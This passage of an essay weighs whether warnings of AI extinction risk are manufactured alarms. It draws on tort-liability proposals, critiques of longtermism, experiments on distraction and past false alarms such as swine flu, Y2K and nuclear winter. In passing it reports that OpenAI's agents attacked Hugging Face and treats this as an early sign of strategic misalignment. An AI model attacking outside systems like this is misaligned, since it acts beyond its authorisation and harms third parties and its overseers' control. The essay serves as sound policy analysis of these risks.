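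Courts have punished experts for false reassurance after disasters that left survivors to complain. After an earthquake killed 309 people in and around the Italian city of L'Aquila in 2009, a judge sentenced six scientists and an official to six years in prison for manslaughter, partly because residents said the experts had persuaded them to stay at home. An appeal court acquitted the scientists in 2014. Penalties that harsh would mostly discourage experts from saying anything, whether alarming or reassuring.

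The law has the same gap for companies. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil points out in *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk* that nobody can sue after human extinction, and that even a much smaller catastrophe could cost more than the company responsible is worth. *The tragedy of the uncommons* (Wiener, 2016) gives this lack of deterrence as one reason societies neglect rare catastrophes. Wiener thinks the best argument for acting early is that we can't learn from experience of such disasters, rather than that we are uncertain about them.

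Weil's solution is to make companies pay before the catastrophe. They would be liable for certain harms even if they had taken reasonable care, and a company whose AI caused a small disaster would also pay for the larger one it had risked. Suppose an AI system does $100 million of damage, and the same carelessness carried a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing everyone. If we again put the loss from extinction at $8 × 10^15, the company would owe $80 billion on top of the compensation. If the chance was one in a billion, it would owe only $8 million. A court would have to choose between sums that differ by a factor of 10,000, based on a probability that experts can't agree on.

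Weil also wants legislators to require developers to buy liability insurance, so that an insurer with its own money at stake has to approve a model. In the discussion under his summary, he accepted that companies might learn to prevent the small accidents that lead to lawsuits without doing much about the large danger. He also accepted that the scheme would work badly if near misses were rare. It is still one of the few proposals under which someone who underestimates an extinction risk would have to pay before the disaster happens.

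Price proposes a softer kind of responsibility in public debate. NASA had officials whose job was to judge the engineers' warnings about *Challenger*, but no institution yet has that job for AI, so he thinks the duty falls on anyone with influence over the discussion. He calls *Nature*'s dismissal of the danger "little short of reckless" because its editors lacked the expertise to be so certain and attacked the motives of the scientists who disagreed. An advocate with millions of viewers has the same duty not to claim more than the evidence supports.

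Some dismissals are specific enough to check. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) argues that "none of the prerequisite phenomena have materialised", naming recursive self-improvement and strategic misalignment (an AI deliberately working against its makers), and that their absence over 60 years should make us more sceptical of a near-term catastrophe. Less than a year later, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate. These are early signs, not the runaway process that people fear, but anyone who lowered their estimate of the risk because there were no such signs should now raise it somewhat.

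### Experts whom nobody elected

The complaint about unelected experts matters more when the experts have more power. The UN's panel of 40 scientists answers to no electorate, but it can only publish reports, which governments are free to ignore. The complaint would be more serious against an inspectorate that could close data centres.

Two researchers who work on existential risk have made the complaint in most detail. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, criticise what they call the techno-utopian approach, which they think has dominated the field since Nick Bostrom's early papers. It combines three beliefs:

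- Transhumanism: there is value in humans becoming, or giving way to, enhanced or digital beings.
- Total utilitarianism: the right action is the one that produces the most well-being, added up over everyone who will ever exist.
- Strong longtermism: in some situations, we should choose whatever is best for the very distant future.

These beliefs affect what counts as a catastrophe. Bostrom's definition of existential risk includes a failure to reach technological maturity. Cremer and Kemp point out that under it, a billion years of fair and sustainable human life without much new technology would count as an existential catastrophe, as would extinction in a nuclear war. They doubt many people would agree, and they cite a survey in which fewer than a quarter of philosophers were consequentialists, the group that includes utilitarians.

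They also criticise the field for comparing dangers by looking for a single hazard that could kill everyone directly. They say this ranks AI above climate change partly because the story about AI is more complete and less constrained by data. They write that a field that does this "will end up writing science fiction". They prefer to ask how much each process adds to the overall chance of extinction, including by making societies more fragile. They are also wary of expected value, which they think leaves the field open to Pascal's mugging.

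The criticism of the definition weakens the extinction warnings less than it weakens wider claims about humanity's potential. Cremer and Kemp accept that people with very different values can agree that extinction is bad, and extinction is the only outcome named in the Statement on AI Risk. Their point is still useful when someone quotes a figure for the risk. The philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at one in six, and journalists have repeatedly reported this as the chance of extinction, which is much narrower.

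Cremer and Kemp's most important idea for the charge of manufactured alarm is response risk, the harm that measures against a feared danger could do. Governments tend to react to a threat by taking emergency powers and hiding how they use them, which the two call the "Stomp Reflex". Their main example is nuclear weapons. The threat of sudden war led the United States to let one person, the president, order a nuclear attack, and to adopt unprecedented official secrecy. Cremer and Kemp doubt that the secrecy did much to stop the weapons from spreading. They also cite a study of natural disasters, which found that more people died where executives used more emergency provisions, after allowing for the size and severity of the disaster. This is only a correlation, and governments that use such powers may be worse at handling disasters for other reasons.

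Response risk doesn't require anyone to lie, because a sincere warning about a real danger can still lead to a tyranny. Cremer and Kemp think Bostrom's surveillance proposals could help bring one about. They add that the armies, technology companies and powerful states that would run the surveillance often create the hazards themselves. Wiener, who favours precaution, warns that measures against one catastrophe can increase the risk of another.

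But Cremer and Kemp don't conclude that governments should leave AI alone. They complain that the field seldom asks how to stop dangerous inventions, because it assumes that progress is inevitable. Their counterexample is a 1976 treaty against using weather modification as a weapon, which seems to have curtailed research into it. They want researchers to separate the science of how people might die out from the ethics of which futures are worth having. They also want researchers to state their assumptions, learn from disaster research and recruit people with more varied backgrounds. And they want assemblies of ordinary citizens to deliberate on any policy before governments adopt it.

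Critics of AI rules may not like what such assemblies decide, because an assembly could well recommend stricter limits on AI than any government has imposed. Cremer and Kemp note that citizens are often more cautious than their governments, and that citizens' assemblies on climate change have recommended sweeping new rules. In the five American polls from 2026, majorities already thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down.

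Unregulated development also lets a few people decide without a vote. The heads of a handful of companies are trying to build superintelligence, and if they are wrong about its safety, everyone bears the consequences. Cremer and Kemp write that choosing which risks to take "must be a democratic endeavour", which applies to companies' choices as well as regulators'. A critic can answer that inventors in a free country don't need the public's permission, and that people who dislike a product needn't buy it. That argument works for products that harm only their buyers, but an extinction would also kill people who had never used a chatbot.

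The reply justifies some public control over AI, but not any particular regulator. Voters can reverse the rules a national legislature sets. A world inspectorate would answer to governments, some of them unelected, so its supporters would have to explain how citizens could challenge its decisions or remove the people who made them.

### Future dangers and present harms

Critics on the left are often less worried about what regulators might do than about what companies already do. Six days after Coxon's resignation, Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, called the press's obsession with doomsday a misdirection from the fact that America's regulators no longer work. He complained that the coverage hardly mentioned corruption or deregulation. *Nature*'s editorial had made a similar argument in 2023. Swoboda and colleagues set it out formally:

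1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects:
   - It increases hype and investment.
   - It lets technology executives dominate debates on AI policy while they advocate self-regulation.
   - It leads companies to frame public discussion around future risks.
   - It leads politicians to focus legislation on AI that may exist one day.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the real harms that AI causes today.
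3. So it distracts from those harms.

For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the worry. Executives are prominent in the debate, but they were already powerful, and executives usually play risks down, as they did in the tobacco and energy industries. As for framing, Google's chief executive publicly called the biased images produced by its Gemini model "unacceptable" and took the feature offline, which drew attention to a present problem rather than the distant future. Politicians have also kept working on present problems. California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes in the same year that he vetoed the bill on catastrophic risks,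 and Biden's executive order covered bias, fraud and lost jobs.

They reject the second premise because attention isn't a fixed quantity. They cite evidence that searches for AI ethics and funding for groups that work on it held steady or grew as worry about extinction increased. They concede that there could be some distraction. For example, removing biased and toxic text from training data helps with present harms but may do nothing about a superintelligence, so a regulator with a limited budget might have to choose between the two problems.

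This is a good case against the claim that the extinction warnings created the industry's power, but a weaker one against the more modest claim that companies take advantage of a debate they didn't start. An executive who wants to avoid questions about biased software can change the subject to superintelligence even if academics raised it first, and Swoboda and colleagues would still say the causal claim fails. Their answer to the modest claim is that frightening people about AI is a risky way to avoid regulation.

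Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper, works at the Future of Life Institute, the campaign group behind the 2023 letter that called for a pause, so he has an interest in showing that extinction warnings do no harm. The paper gives his affiliation on its first page, and readers can check its examples.

### Testing for distraction

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the argument on members of the public. They ran three online experiments in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five headlines, with opening lines, about AI as an existential threat. Other groups read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the texts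 would differ in topic but not in tone.

Participants then rated whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. As intended, the extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June. The table shows how the same headlines changed ratings of present harms, compared with the control group. If the headlines had distracted people from these harms, the changes should be negative.

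| Rating of present harms | Earlier experiment | June experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Capability (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.18 (February) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 (May) | +0.07 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 (May) | +0.11 |

Only the fall of 0.42 supports the distraction argument. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and anyone who tests that many will find some effects by luck, so they adjusted their results for the number of tests. After the adjustment, the fall had a p-value of 0.051, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. It also didn't reappear in June. The two results for impact average to a fall of about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale, which is too small to worry about much even if it is real.

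In every group, people thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than an existential catastrophe, and more likely to do so. The participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and weren't a random sample of the public. They gave their ratings after reading a few headlines once, not after the months of coverage that followed Coxon's resignation. In a University of Zurich announcement, Hoes said only that talk about distant dangers doesn't "automatically" make people less alert to current ones. That qualification matters because someone can rate two problems as equally serious and write to their senator about only one of them.

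The experiments also leave out legislators, regulators and donors, the people whose attention most concerns the critics. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes this limit and contrasts the result with the argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential policy agendas can create a "visibility gap" around harms researchers have already documented.

In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) analysed reports from the 18 American state AI committees that had published any. The reports discussed risks briefly and vaguely, and consistently emphasised AI's benefits more. If these committees were distracted from present harms, the promise of AI was a more likely cause than fear of extinction.

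Studies of the press and of public opinion also suggest that extinction had not drawn attention away from present harms. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that news reports concentrate on tangible harms to society more than research papers do. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that extinction was the least effective theme in every demographic group, while jobs and children were the most effective. Extinction would therefore have been a poor subject for a company that wanted to distract the public. All of this evidence predates September 2026, and the balance may have changed since.

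### AlgorithmWatch's position

AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin nonprofit that investigates the effects of automated systems, published the most careful version of the complaint in 2025, Müller and Spielkamp's *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*. They say the organisation takes long-term risks seriously but objects to the outsized attention superintelligence receives while capable models already need regulating. It finds three faults in the reasoning behind that focus.

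The first fault is determinism, which treats superintelligence as bound to arrive, so that people debate how to align it instead of whether they want it. The second is false precision. Surveys of experts collect personal judgements about something unprecedented, but the results look like measurements. The third is an illusion of neutrality. Everyone agrees that extinction is bad, so a policy of preventing it seems neutral, but the calculations behind it leave out dignity and justice because nobody can put a number on them.

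Müller and Spielkamp think this suits the companies. If AI stays under control, profits are safe, and if it kills everyone, profits no longer matter, so worrying about superintelligence costs investors nothing. Companies can also point to their safety research while "avoiding accountability for more immediate harms". Müller and Spielkamp also cite the money and influence behind the long-term view. Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, had directed $336 million to AI safety research, and its fellowship programme placed an adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy.

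They accept that work on present and future harms could go together in theory, but say it can't while longtermists multiply even a small chance of extinction by a practically infinite number of future people, because no present harm could outweigh the result. This is a fair objection to strong longtermism, but many AI safety advocates don't rely on that view. A 10% chance of death within a decade would be an emergency for people alive today, and the earlier calculation of when a safety measure is worthwhile didn't count future generations. The charge of determinism fits companies that say someone will build superintelligence anyway, but not Yudkowsky, who wants governments to stop them.

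AlgorithmWatch instead starts from people's rights. It develops ways to assess how a system affects fundamental rights, tests what chatbots tell voters about elections, and investigates data centres and the working conditions of people who train AI. Much of this work would also help against larger dangers. Müller and Spielkamp suggest that human rights violations could weaken democracy until countries can no longer cooperate against an existential threat. They admit that their claim that longtermists neglect such risks needs more research.

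### Remedies for both sides

Several remedies would make it harder to get away with a false alarm or a false reassurance.

| Remedy | What people who warn would do | What people who dismiss the warnings would do | In AI policy in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dated public forecasts | Name an event short of extinction, with a date and a probability | Name the event that would change their minds | Voluntary, and some people on each side do it |
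| Disclosed funding | Declare donors and shares in AI companies | Declare the same | Partial |
| Published evidence | Release the tests behind claims of danger | Release the tests behind claims of safety | Partial, since California's SB 53 requires some openness but companies still withhold a lot |
| Independent review | Let outsiders check their claims | Let outsiders check theirs | Partial, through testing institutes, the UN panel and the auditors promised in the White House accord |
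| Expiry dates | Accept that emergency powers lapse unless legislators renew them | Accept that bans on regulation lapse too | No general rule |

Scored forecasts already exist, but almost all concern what AI can do rather than how it will misbehave. Governments could change this with little effort. A minister who cites an extinction risk in support of a law, or who rejects a law because they consider the risk negligible, could publish a forecast of AI misbehavior alongside the decision and report two years later on whether it was accurate.

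Disclosure of funding is patchy. American charities must publish their accounts, but they can usually keep donors' names out of the public version. Large gifts can also be slow to become widely known. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) dates the Future of Life Institute's gift of more than $600 million to 2024, although the institute received the cryptocurrency in 2021. Disclosure rules should also cover the industry's side, including people paid by companies or political committees to attack safety advocates online.

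Evidence about unreleased models is harder to publish because some of it could help competitors or criminals. An independent reviewer can read the confidential material and say publicly whether it supports the company's claims, as METR did at Anthropic. The reviewer should be able to report that a company has exaggerated a danger as well as that it has hidden one. The White House accord's auditors could do this if they had a deadline and companies faced a penalty for ignoring them.

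Expiry dates are the most direct protection against response risk, but they only force a vote on renewal. In 2001, Congress set 16 of the Patriot Act's surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005, but in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. One of the other two, which the government had used to collect Americans' phone records in bulk, lapsed in 2020 when legislators couldn't agree on renewing it. AI safety advocates could reasonably worry that a similar deadlock would abruptly end a treaty on superintelligence. The treaty could avoid this by letting only its harshest powers lapse, such as surveillance of individuals, while keeping duties to report large training runs in force.

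People who dismiss the danger have their own equivalent of an emergency power, which is a ban on regulation. Migineishvili and colleagues recount that the Trump administration proposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation and Congress rejected it. A moratorium that long is a bet that nothing AI does in ten years will justify new state rules. Officials can underestimate a danger as well as overestimate it, so if emergency powers should lapse, a ban on regulation should lapse just as soon.

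## What the record of past alarms shows

Critics who think the AI warnings overestimate the danger often argue that people have predicted technological doom for a century and we are still here. Yann LeCun has compared fears of AI doom to old fears about coffee, as algon33 recounts in *the doomers were right*. Scott Alexander replies to this argument on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that people also worried too little about tobacco, leaded petrol and OxyContin, so examples of false alarms prove nothing until someone shows that false alarms are more common than ignored dangers. He admits that his own side makes a similar mistake when it recalls that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear chain reactions less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of one.

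### A century of predicted doom

Ben Landau-Taylor's April 2026 essay in Palladium, *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, is a much better version of the argument. He writes that the public began to fear that technology would destroy civilisation only after 1918, when people had seen what machine guns and mass production could do, and not during the Industrial Revolution. In the 1860s some intellectuals worried that coal would run out and that industry would end with it, but hardly anyone else cared. In 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, told Parliament that air power would wipe out European civilisation in the next war. Clement Attlee, a future prime minister, wanted to put civil aviation under international control.

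The next war came, and civilisation survived it. Landau-Taylor estimates that the Second World War killed about 7% of Europe's people, roughly the same share as the Thirty Years' War, which soldiers fought with pikes and muskets. Since then the public has feared one specific technology after another: radioactive fallout, nuclear winter, overpopulation, the exhaustion of resources, pollution, global warming and now AI. He thinks each scare goes through the same stages:

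1. Intellectuals describe something that would destroy civilisation if it went far enough. They are usually right. Enough radioactive cobalt, spread evenly over the Earth, would kill everyone outside a shelter.
2. Some of them argue that it could happen within a decade or two. They rely on looser assumptions here, though the careful ones say so.
3. Activists, journalists and novelists repeat the story without the caveats.
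4. After 20 or 30 years, people lose interest. Nobody announces that the apocalypse is off.

The weak point is the step from saying that thinking machines could replace us to saying that they soon will. The idea that they might replace us goes back at least to a Czech play of 1920. Landau-Taylor thinks Eliezer Yudkowsky and his followers mainly lent intellectual authority to the claim that such machines are close. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, he thinks the numbers behind such claims are feelings expressed as numbers. That criticism is fair for many estimates of extinction risk, but less fair for forecasts of AI capabilities, since most forecasters in the 2022 tournament underestimated how fast AI would progress.

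He also says that calls for world government have accompanied every one of these scares. He is right about nuclear weapons. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority to control atomic energy, and the Soviet Union rejected it. He gives no examples for overpopulation or pollution. People will ask for international control of a supposed danger that crosses borders, whether or not the danger is real.

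Landau-Taylor accepts that technology becomes more destructive over time, that we are surely closer to destroying ourselves than we were in 1918, and that each prediction should be considered on its technical merits. He doesn't conclude that AI is safe, but he wants people to demand a complete argument before they believe the next prediction.

### Which of the predictions failed

Nuclear winter is Landau-Taylor's weakest example. In the 1980s researchers calculated that burning cities would send soot high into the atmosphere, where it would block sunlight for years and ruin harvests. Landau-Taylor writes that activist scientists largely invented these models and that two events contradicted them. Smoke from Kuwait's burning oil wells stayed low in 1991, and smoke from Canadian wildfires reached the stratosphere in 2017 but dispersed faster than the models predicted. But the Canadian fires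 also supported one part of the theory, which depends on sunlight heating soot and lifting it higher. Pengfei Yu and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2019 that this process had raised the smoke from 12 to 23 kilometres within two months.

The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review ordered by Congress, neither confirms nor dismisses nuclear winter. It found that scientists don't know very well how much soot burning cities would emit, and that many earlier studies assumed more warheads than the world now has. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) reports that scientists largely agree that a lot of soot in the stratosphere would cool the whole planet, but disagree about how much would get there. University scientists tend to find severe effects, scientists at the weapons laboratories tend to find mild ones, and each side suspects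 the other's motives. In the 1980s Edward Teller, a weapons physicist, called the astronomer Carl Sagan a "propagandizer".

The theory is about what would follow a nuclear war. There hasn't been a large one, so neither the theory nor the earlier fear of fallout can be a failed prediction. Even CSIS, whose essay calls AI the latest in a series of panics, makes an exception for nuclear war as a real existential risk.

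Pollution is a poor example for a different reason. Landau-Taylor says that industry solved the problem, but also that most wealthy countries required companies to install the necessary equipment in the 1970s. He also mentions the replacement of the gases that damaged the ozone layer. If governments acted because scientists had warned them, the warnings helped solve these problems.

He is right that there was no scientific basis for the popular claim that global warming would make the Earth uninhabitable. Climate scientists' own forecasts have been much more accurate. Zeke Hausfather and colleagues checked 17 model projections published between 1970 and 2007, and 14 matched the later warming once the researchers accounted for differences between assumed and actual emissions and other influences on the climate.

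That leaves three clear failures: the mass famines predicted in *The Population Bomb*, the exhaustion of resources, and the interwar fear of bombing. Landau-Taylor points out that metals and fossil fuels are far more abundant now than when people predicted they would run out. In 1937 British planners expected German bombers to kill 600,000 people in 60 days, but German bombing killed about 60,000 British civilians in the whole war. Three failures justify suspicion of anyone who says that civilisation will end within a decade, but Landau-Taylor's original list was longer.

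### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, tried to count the false alarms among warnings that critics of regulation had called false or overblown. They found 88 such warnings by searching for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares" and by interviewing experts. They then compared each warning with the current science, looking first at reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization (WHO), then at those by national agencies, and at journal articles if neither had covered the subject.

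A case had to pass two tests to count as a false positive. As Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, explain, regulators must have acted against the suspected risk, and later evidence must have shown with "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the risk wasn't there. The 88 cases came out like this:

| Category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Destruction of the ozone layer |
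| Evidence uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| Regulators never acted | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics looked at only some of the risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Acting on one risk would create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

The other three false positives were warning labels on saccharin, American reluctance to allow food irradiation, and a 1971 decision to plant extra corn because officials expected a blight to return and destroy much of the harvest.

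The swine flu case is the most instructive. In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new flu virus that resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic, and one of them died. President Ford decided to vaccinate the entire country. One member of the government's advisory committee suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the virus spread, but the committee never properly discussed the idea. About 40 million people had the injection. The epidemic never came, and the vaccine appeared to cause a rare nerve disease in roughly one recipient in 100,000 to 200,000. Ralph Nader's Health Research Group hinted at a plot to waste taxpayers' money, and two congressmen suspected a windfall for the manufacturers. Hansen and Tickner found a simpler explanation, that the outbreak fitted three theories about flu that scientists believed at the time. Even in hindsight, they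 aren't sure the decision was wrong.

Hansen and his co-authors concluded that fear of false positives is not a reasonable argument against precaution. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that their criteria could label a risk "real" when nobody had shown any harm. For example, they had treated regulators' deliberately pessimistic assumptions as true values, and ambiguous statistical associations as causes. These choices could explain why they found so few false alarms. Their list gives the objection some support, because it classes monosodium glutamate as a real risk, while the US Food and Drug Administration regards it as generally safe.

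Given Cox's criticism, the study's four false alarms don't show how often alarms are false. They are an eighth of the 32 cases that the study classifies as either real or false. If all the uncertain cases also turned out to be false, the share would be 36 out of 64, or 56%, even if all 28 cases classified as real were accepted. The study's definition also excludes false alarms that did harm without regulatory action. Parents who feared the MMR vaccine stopped having their children vaccinated, but the case doesn't count because health agencies kept recommending the vaccine. Most of the AI extinction warnings wouldn't count either, even if they were fabricated, because they have led to so little binding regulation.

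But the study does test how far to trust people who call a warning false. Their lists of false alarms included ozone depletion, acid rain, PCBs, and lung cancer from second-hand smoke. These dangers were real, even if Cox is right about many of the doubtful cases.

### The same cases with the opposite result

By contrast, Armstrong, Green and Soon (2011), in *Research to date on Forecasting for the Manmade Global Warming Alarm*, told a congressional committee that they had found 26 past alarms comparable to the one about global warming, and that none of the forecasts had proved correct. Green (2011), in *The Global Warming Alarm*, explains that the 26 came from 71 suggestions, and that each had to involve a forecast catastrophe, the support of experts, politicians and the media, and calls for strong action.

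Armstrong and Green's list of incorrect alarms includes asbestos and lung disease, lead in petrol, and tobacco smoke. At least four of their cases are also among Hansen's 28 real risks: acid rain, the ozone layer, radon and second-hand smoke. Gelman (2013), in *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles*, looked up radon, which he had researched himself. Armstrong and Green had scored the radon forecast at −1, their code for an effect opposite to the one forecast, which would mean that radon in the home saves lives.

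Allan Mazur, a sociologist at Syracuse University, avoided part of this problem by using a list of 31 public controversies over health risks from 1948 to 1971, which another researcher had drawn up a generation earlier. According to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of his book, Mazur judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 mistaken. Warnings that came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution were true more often than those from officials or campaigners. Warnings heavily promoted in the press were as likely to be valid as the rest, so the publicity for Coxon's resignation is not evidence for or against his warning.

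### When the warning changes the outcome

Dangers that people prevented are a problem for all these counts. Suppose the measures against a danger have a 95% chance of working if the danger is real. The chance of no disaster is then 95% if the danger is real and 100% if it isn't, so the absence of a disaster favours the sceptics by a likelihood ratio of only 1.05. If nobody had acted, and a real danger had an 80% chance of striking, the same absence would favour them by a ratio of 5. People who forget about the measures therefore overestimate how strongly the absence of a disaster supports the sceptics.

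Many people call this the prevention paradox, but the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose coined that phrase in 1981 to describe how a measure can greatly benefit a population while offering little to each person in it.

Investigators can tell an averted danger from a false one by looking at places that took no precautions, at tests from before the precautions, or at what happened after people relaxed them. They can use the third method for the fear of engineered germs in the 1970s. The biochemist Paul Berg had combined DNA from a virus that causes cancer with bacterial DNA, and planned to put it into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues persuaded him to stop. In 1974 a committee under Berg asked biologists everywhere to suspend certain experiments, and they did. The next year scientists, lawyers and policymakers met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the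 research could resume under strict rules, but that the most dangerous experiments should not. The American government made following the rules a condition of funding, then loosened them over the following decades as the work proved mostly safe.

The Asilomar committee was restricting its own members' work, which counts against calling its alarm manufactured, even though the episode involved a speculative danger, an international conference and new rules. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* quotes Berg's admission in 2015 that the members believed the experiments "probably had little or no risk", but he added that nobody could say the risk was zero. In 2007 he said they had overestimated the danger but had been sensible to be careful without data. The years of safe research under looser rules suggest that he was right about the overestimate, though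 they are weaker evidence about the forbidden experiments. The caution also did little to delay research, since the moratorium lasted less than a year.

The year 2000 bug is harder to judge. Many programs stored only the last two digits of a year, so after 31 December 1999 they might read "00" as 1900. Governments and companies spent several hundred billion dollars on repairs, and the night passed with few serious failures. The bug did cause real problems, although critics of the AI warnings now cite it as a hoax. On 28 December 1999, thousands of card readers in British shops stopped working because they checked dates a few days ahead. A hospital computer in Sheffield later miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them were wrongly told that they had a low risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

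The Y2K sceptics' best evidence is that countries such as Italy and Russia did far less to prepare than Britain or the United States and had no great trouble either. This suggests that some of the money spent on repairs was wasted and that the predictions of failing power grids were exaggerated. The comparison is imperfect because those countries depended less on computers and used a lot of foreign software that its makers had already repaired. The warning that programs would fail was true, and nobody knows how bad the failures would have been if all the programmers had ignored it.

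### The pandemic that parliamentarians called a fake

The 2009 flu pandemic led to a formal accusation that the alarm had been manufactured. A new virus appeared that spring, and the WHO declared a pandemic on 11 June. Governments ordered huge quantities of vaccine. Laboratories confirmed only about 18,500 deaths, while seasonal flu kills at least 250,000 people in a typical year. Wolfgang Wodarg, a German doctor, sat in the parliamentary assembly of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation. He proposed an inquiry titled "Faked Pandemics" and alleged that drug companies had influenced scientists and officials in order to sell their products.

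He had more evidence than most people who make the charge against AI safety advocates. The *British Medical Journal* reported that experts who helped write the WHO's pandemic guidance had taken money from drug companies. Shortly before the declaration, the WHO had also removed a statement on its website that pandemics cause enormous numbers of deaths. In June 2010 the assembly criticised the WHO's secrecy and said the response had wasted public money and frightened people without justification.

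An outside committee chaired by Harvey Fineberg, who had co-written a well-known study of the 1976 swine flu affair, reported in May 2011. It found no evidence of malfeasance or of commercial influence on the WHO's decisions, but it criticized the WHO for keeping its emergency advisers' names secret and for lacking a consistent way to describe a pandemic's severity. Critics had some reason to be wary of the review because the WHO had set it up, but nobody has since produced evidence of the plot Wodarg described.

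In 2012 Fatimah Dawood and colleagues also estimated that the virus had killed about 284,000 people in its first year, 15 times the confirmed number, most of them under 65. Even so, it was much milder than officials had feared, and the vaccine doesn't seem to be the main reason. Poland refused to buy any and did not fare obviously worse than its neighbours. One vaccine, Pandemrix, caused narcolepsy in a small number of people, mostly children and teenagers. The WHO sincerely overestimated a real danger. Critics could reasonably have called its warning exaggerated, but the evidence didn't support calling it fake.

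### Warnings that no survivor can confirm

Survivors will always find that every past extinction warning proved false, so that record is very weak evidence about the next warning. Suppose a thousand civilisations each receive one such warning and ignore it. If half the warnings are true, 500 civilisations die out, and people in the other 500 remember a false warning. If only one warning in a hundred is true, 990 civilisations survive, and their people remember the same thing. Some philosophers think survival is still evidence of safety, because a safer universe would contain more survivors, but others reject that reasoning.

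This does not excuse most of the failed predictions on Landau-Taylor's list. Baldwin expected European civilisation to end and Paul Ehrlich expected hundreds of millions to starve, but many people would have survived either disaster and could have confirmed the prediction. The failure of those predictions is therefore evidence about how reliable people who forecast collapse are.

Physicists have found evidence about extinction risks that doesn't depend on our own survival. Before a new collider opened at Brookhaven in New York State in 2000, press reports raised the fear that it might destroy the planet. One possibility was that it would create strangelets, hypothetical particles that might convert ordinary matter into more of themselves. According to AI Impacts, physicists pointed out that cosmic rays had bombarded the Moon for ages without destroying it. Others used the frequency of exploding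 stars to put the chance of disaster below 2 in 100 million, since astronomers would be alive to notice if strangelets were destroying distant stars. The physicists also considered whether a collision could make empty space collapse, and argued that our existence shows cosmic rays have never caused this. The AI Impacts essay is rightly sceptical of that argument, because nobody would exist to observe it if they had. For AI, comparable evidence would have to come from failures small enough for people to survive and study.

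### Choosing what to compare AI with

Even with a complete and accurate record of past alarms, people could disagree about which ones resemble the alarm about AI. Laplace's rule of succession shows how much an estimate of the chance that the AI warning will come true depends on which alarms are counted. If you start with no idea how often warnings of some kind come true, and s out of n have come true so far, the rule gives the next one a chance of (s + 1) / (n + 2).

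| Comparison class | Cases | Came true | Chance for the next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental alarms, as Armstrong and colleagues scored them | 26 | 0 | 4% |
| Popular predictions of doom before AI, as Palladium lists them | 7 | 0 | 11% |
| Health warnings from 1948 to 1971, as Mazur judged them | 31 | 18 | 58% |
| Fears of the makers of the atomic bomb and recombinant DNA | 2 | 0 | 25% |
| The same, plus two more warnings by makers | 4 | 2 | 50% |

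AI safety advocates tend to prefer the class of warnings given by a technology's own makers, because makers know the technology and usually have something to lose by frightening people. The first two warnings in this class were false alarms, since the atmosphere didn't catch fire and the engineered bacteria caused no plague. But other examples are easy to find. Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned in 1945 that careless use would breed resistant bacteria. The same year, a group of Manhattan Project scientists warned that using the bomb without notice would start a nuclear arms race. Both warnings were right, and adding them doubles the estimate. A critic could correctly object that neither was about extinction, but most of the false alarms that critics cite weren't either.

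The rule treats every case in a class as equally relevant, but the cases in each of these lists are not. Landau-Taylor's seven include nuclear winter, which nobody has tested, and pollution, which governments cleaned up. His 11% is also almost the same as the figure Evan Hubinger gave for extinction within a decade, so someone who took the record of failed doomsday predictions at face value would have no reason to call Hubinger's estimate absurd.

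## Evidence that separates a real AI danger from a manufactured one

The record of past alarms gives at best a starting estimate. To move far from it, people need evidence that would be common if AI were dangerous and rare if someone had made the danger up. A frightened resignation letter or a grave press release could turn up in either case. Five tests do better:

1. Outsiders can reproduce the finding. A company can write what it likes about its own model, but it has much less control over what a government laboratory sees when it runs its own tests.
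2. The warning specifies a mechanism that others can check. Detail alone isn't enough. In February 2003 Colin Powell described Iraq's mobile germ laboratories to the UN Security Council in great detail, relying on an informant who had invented them.
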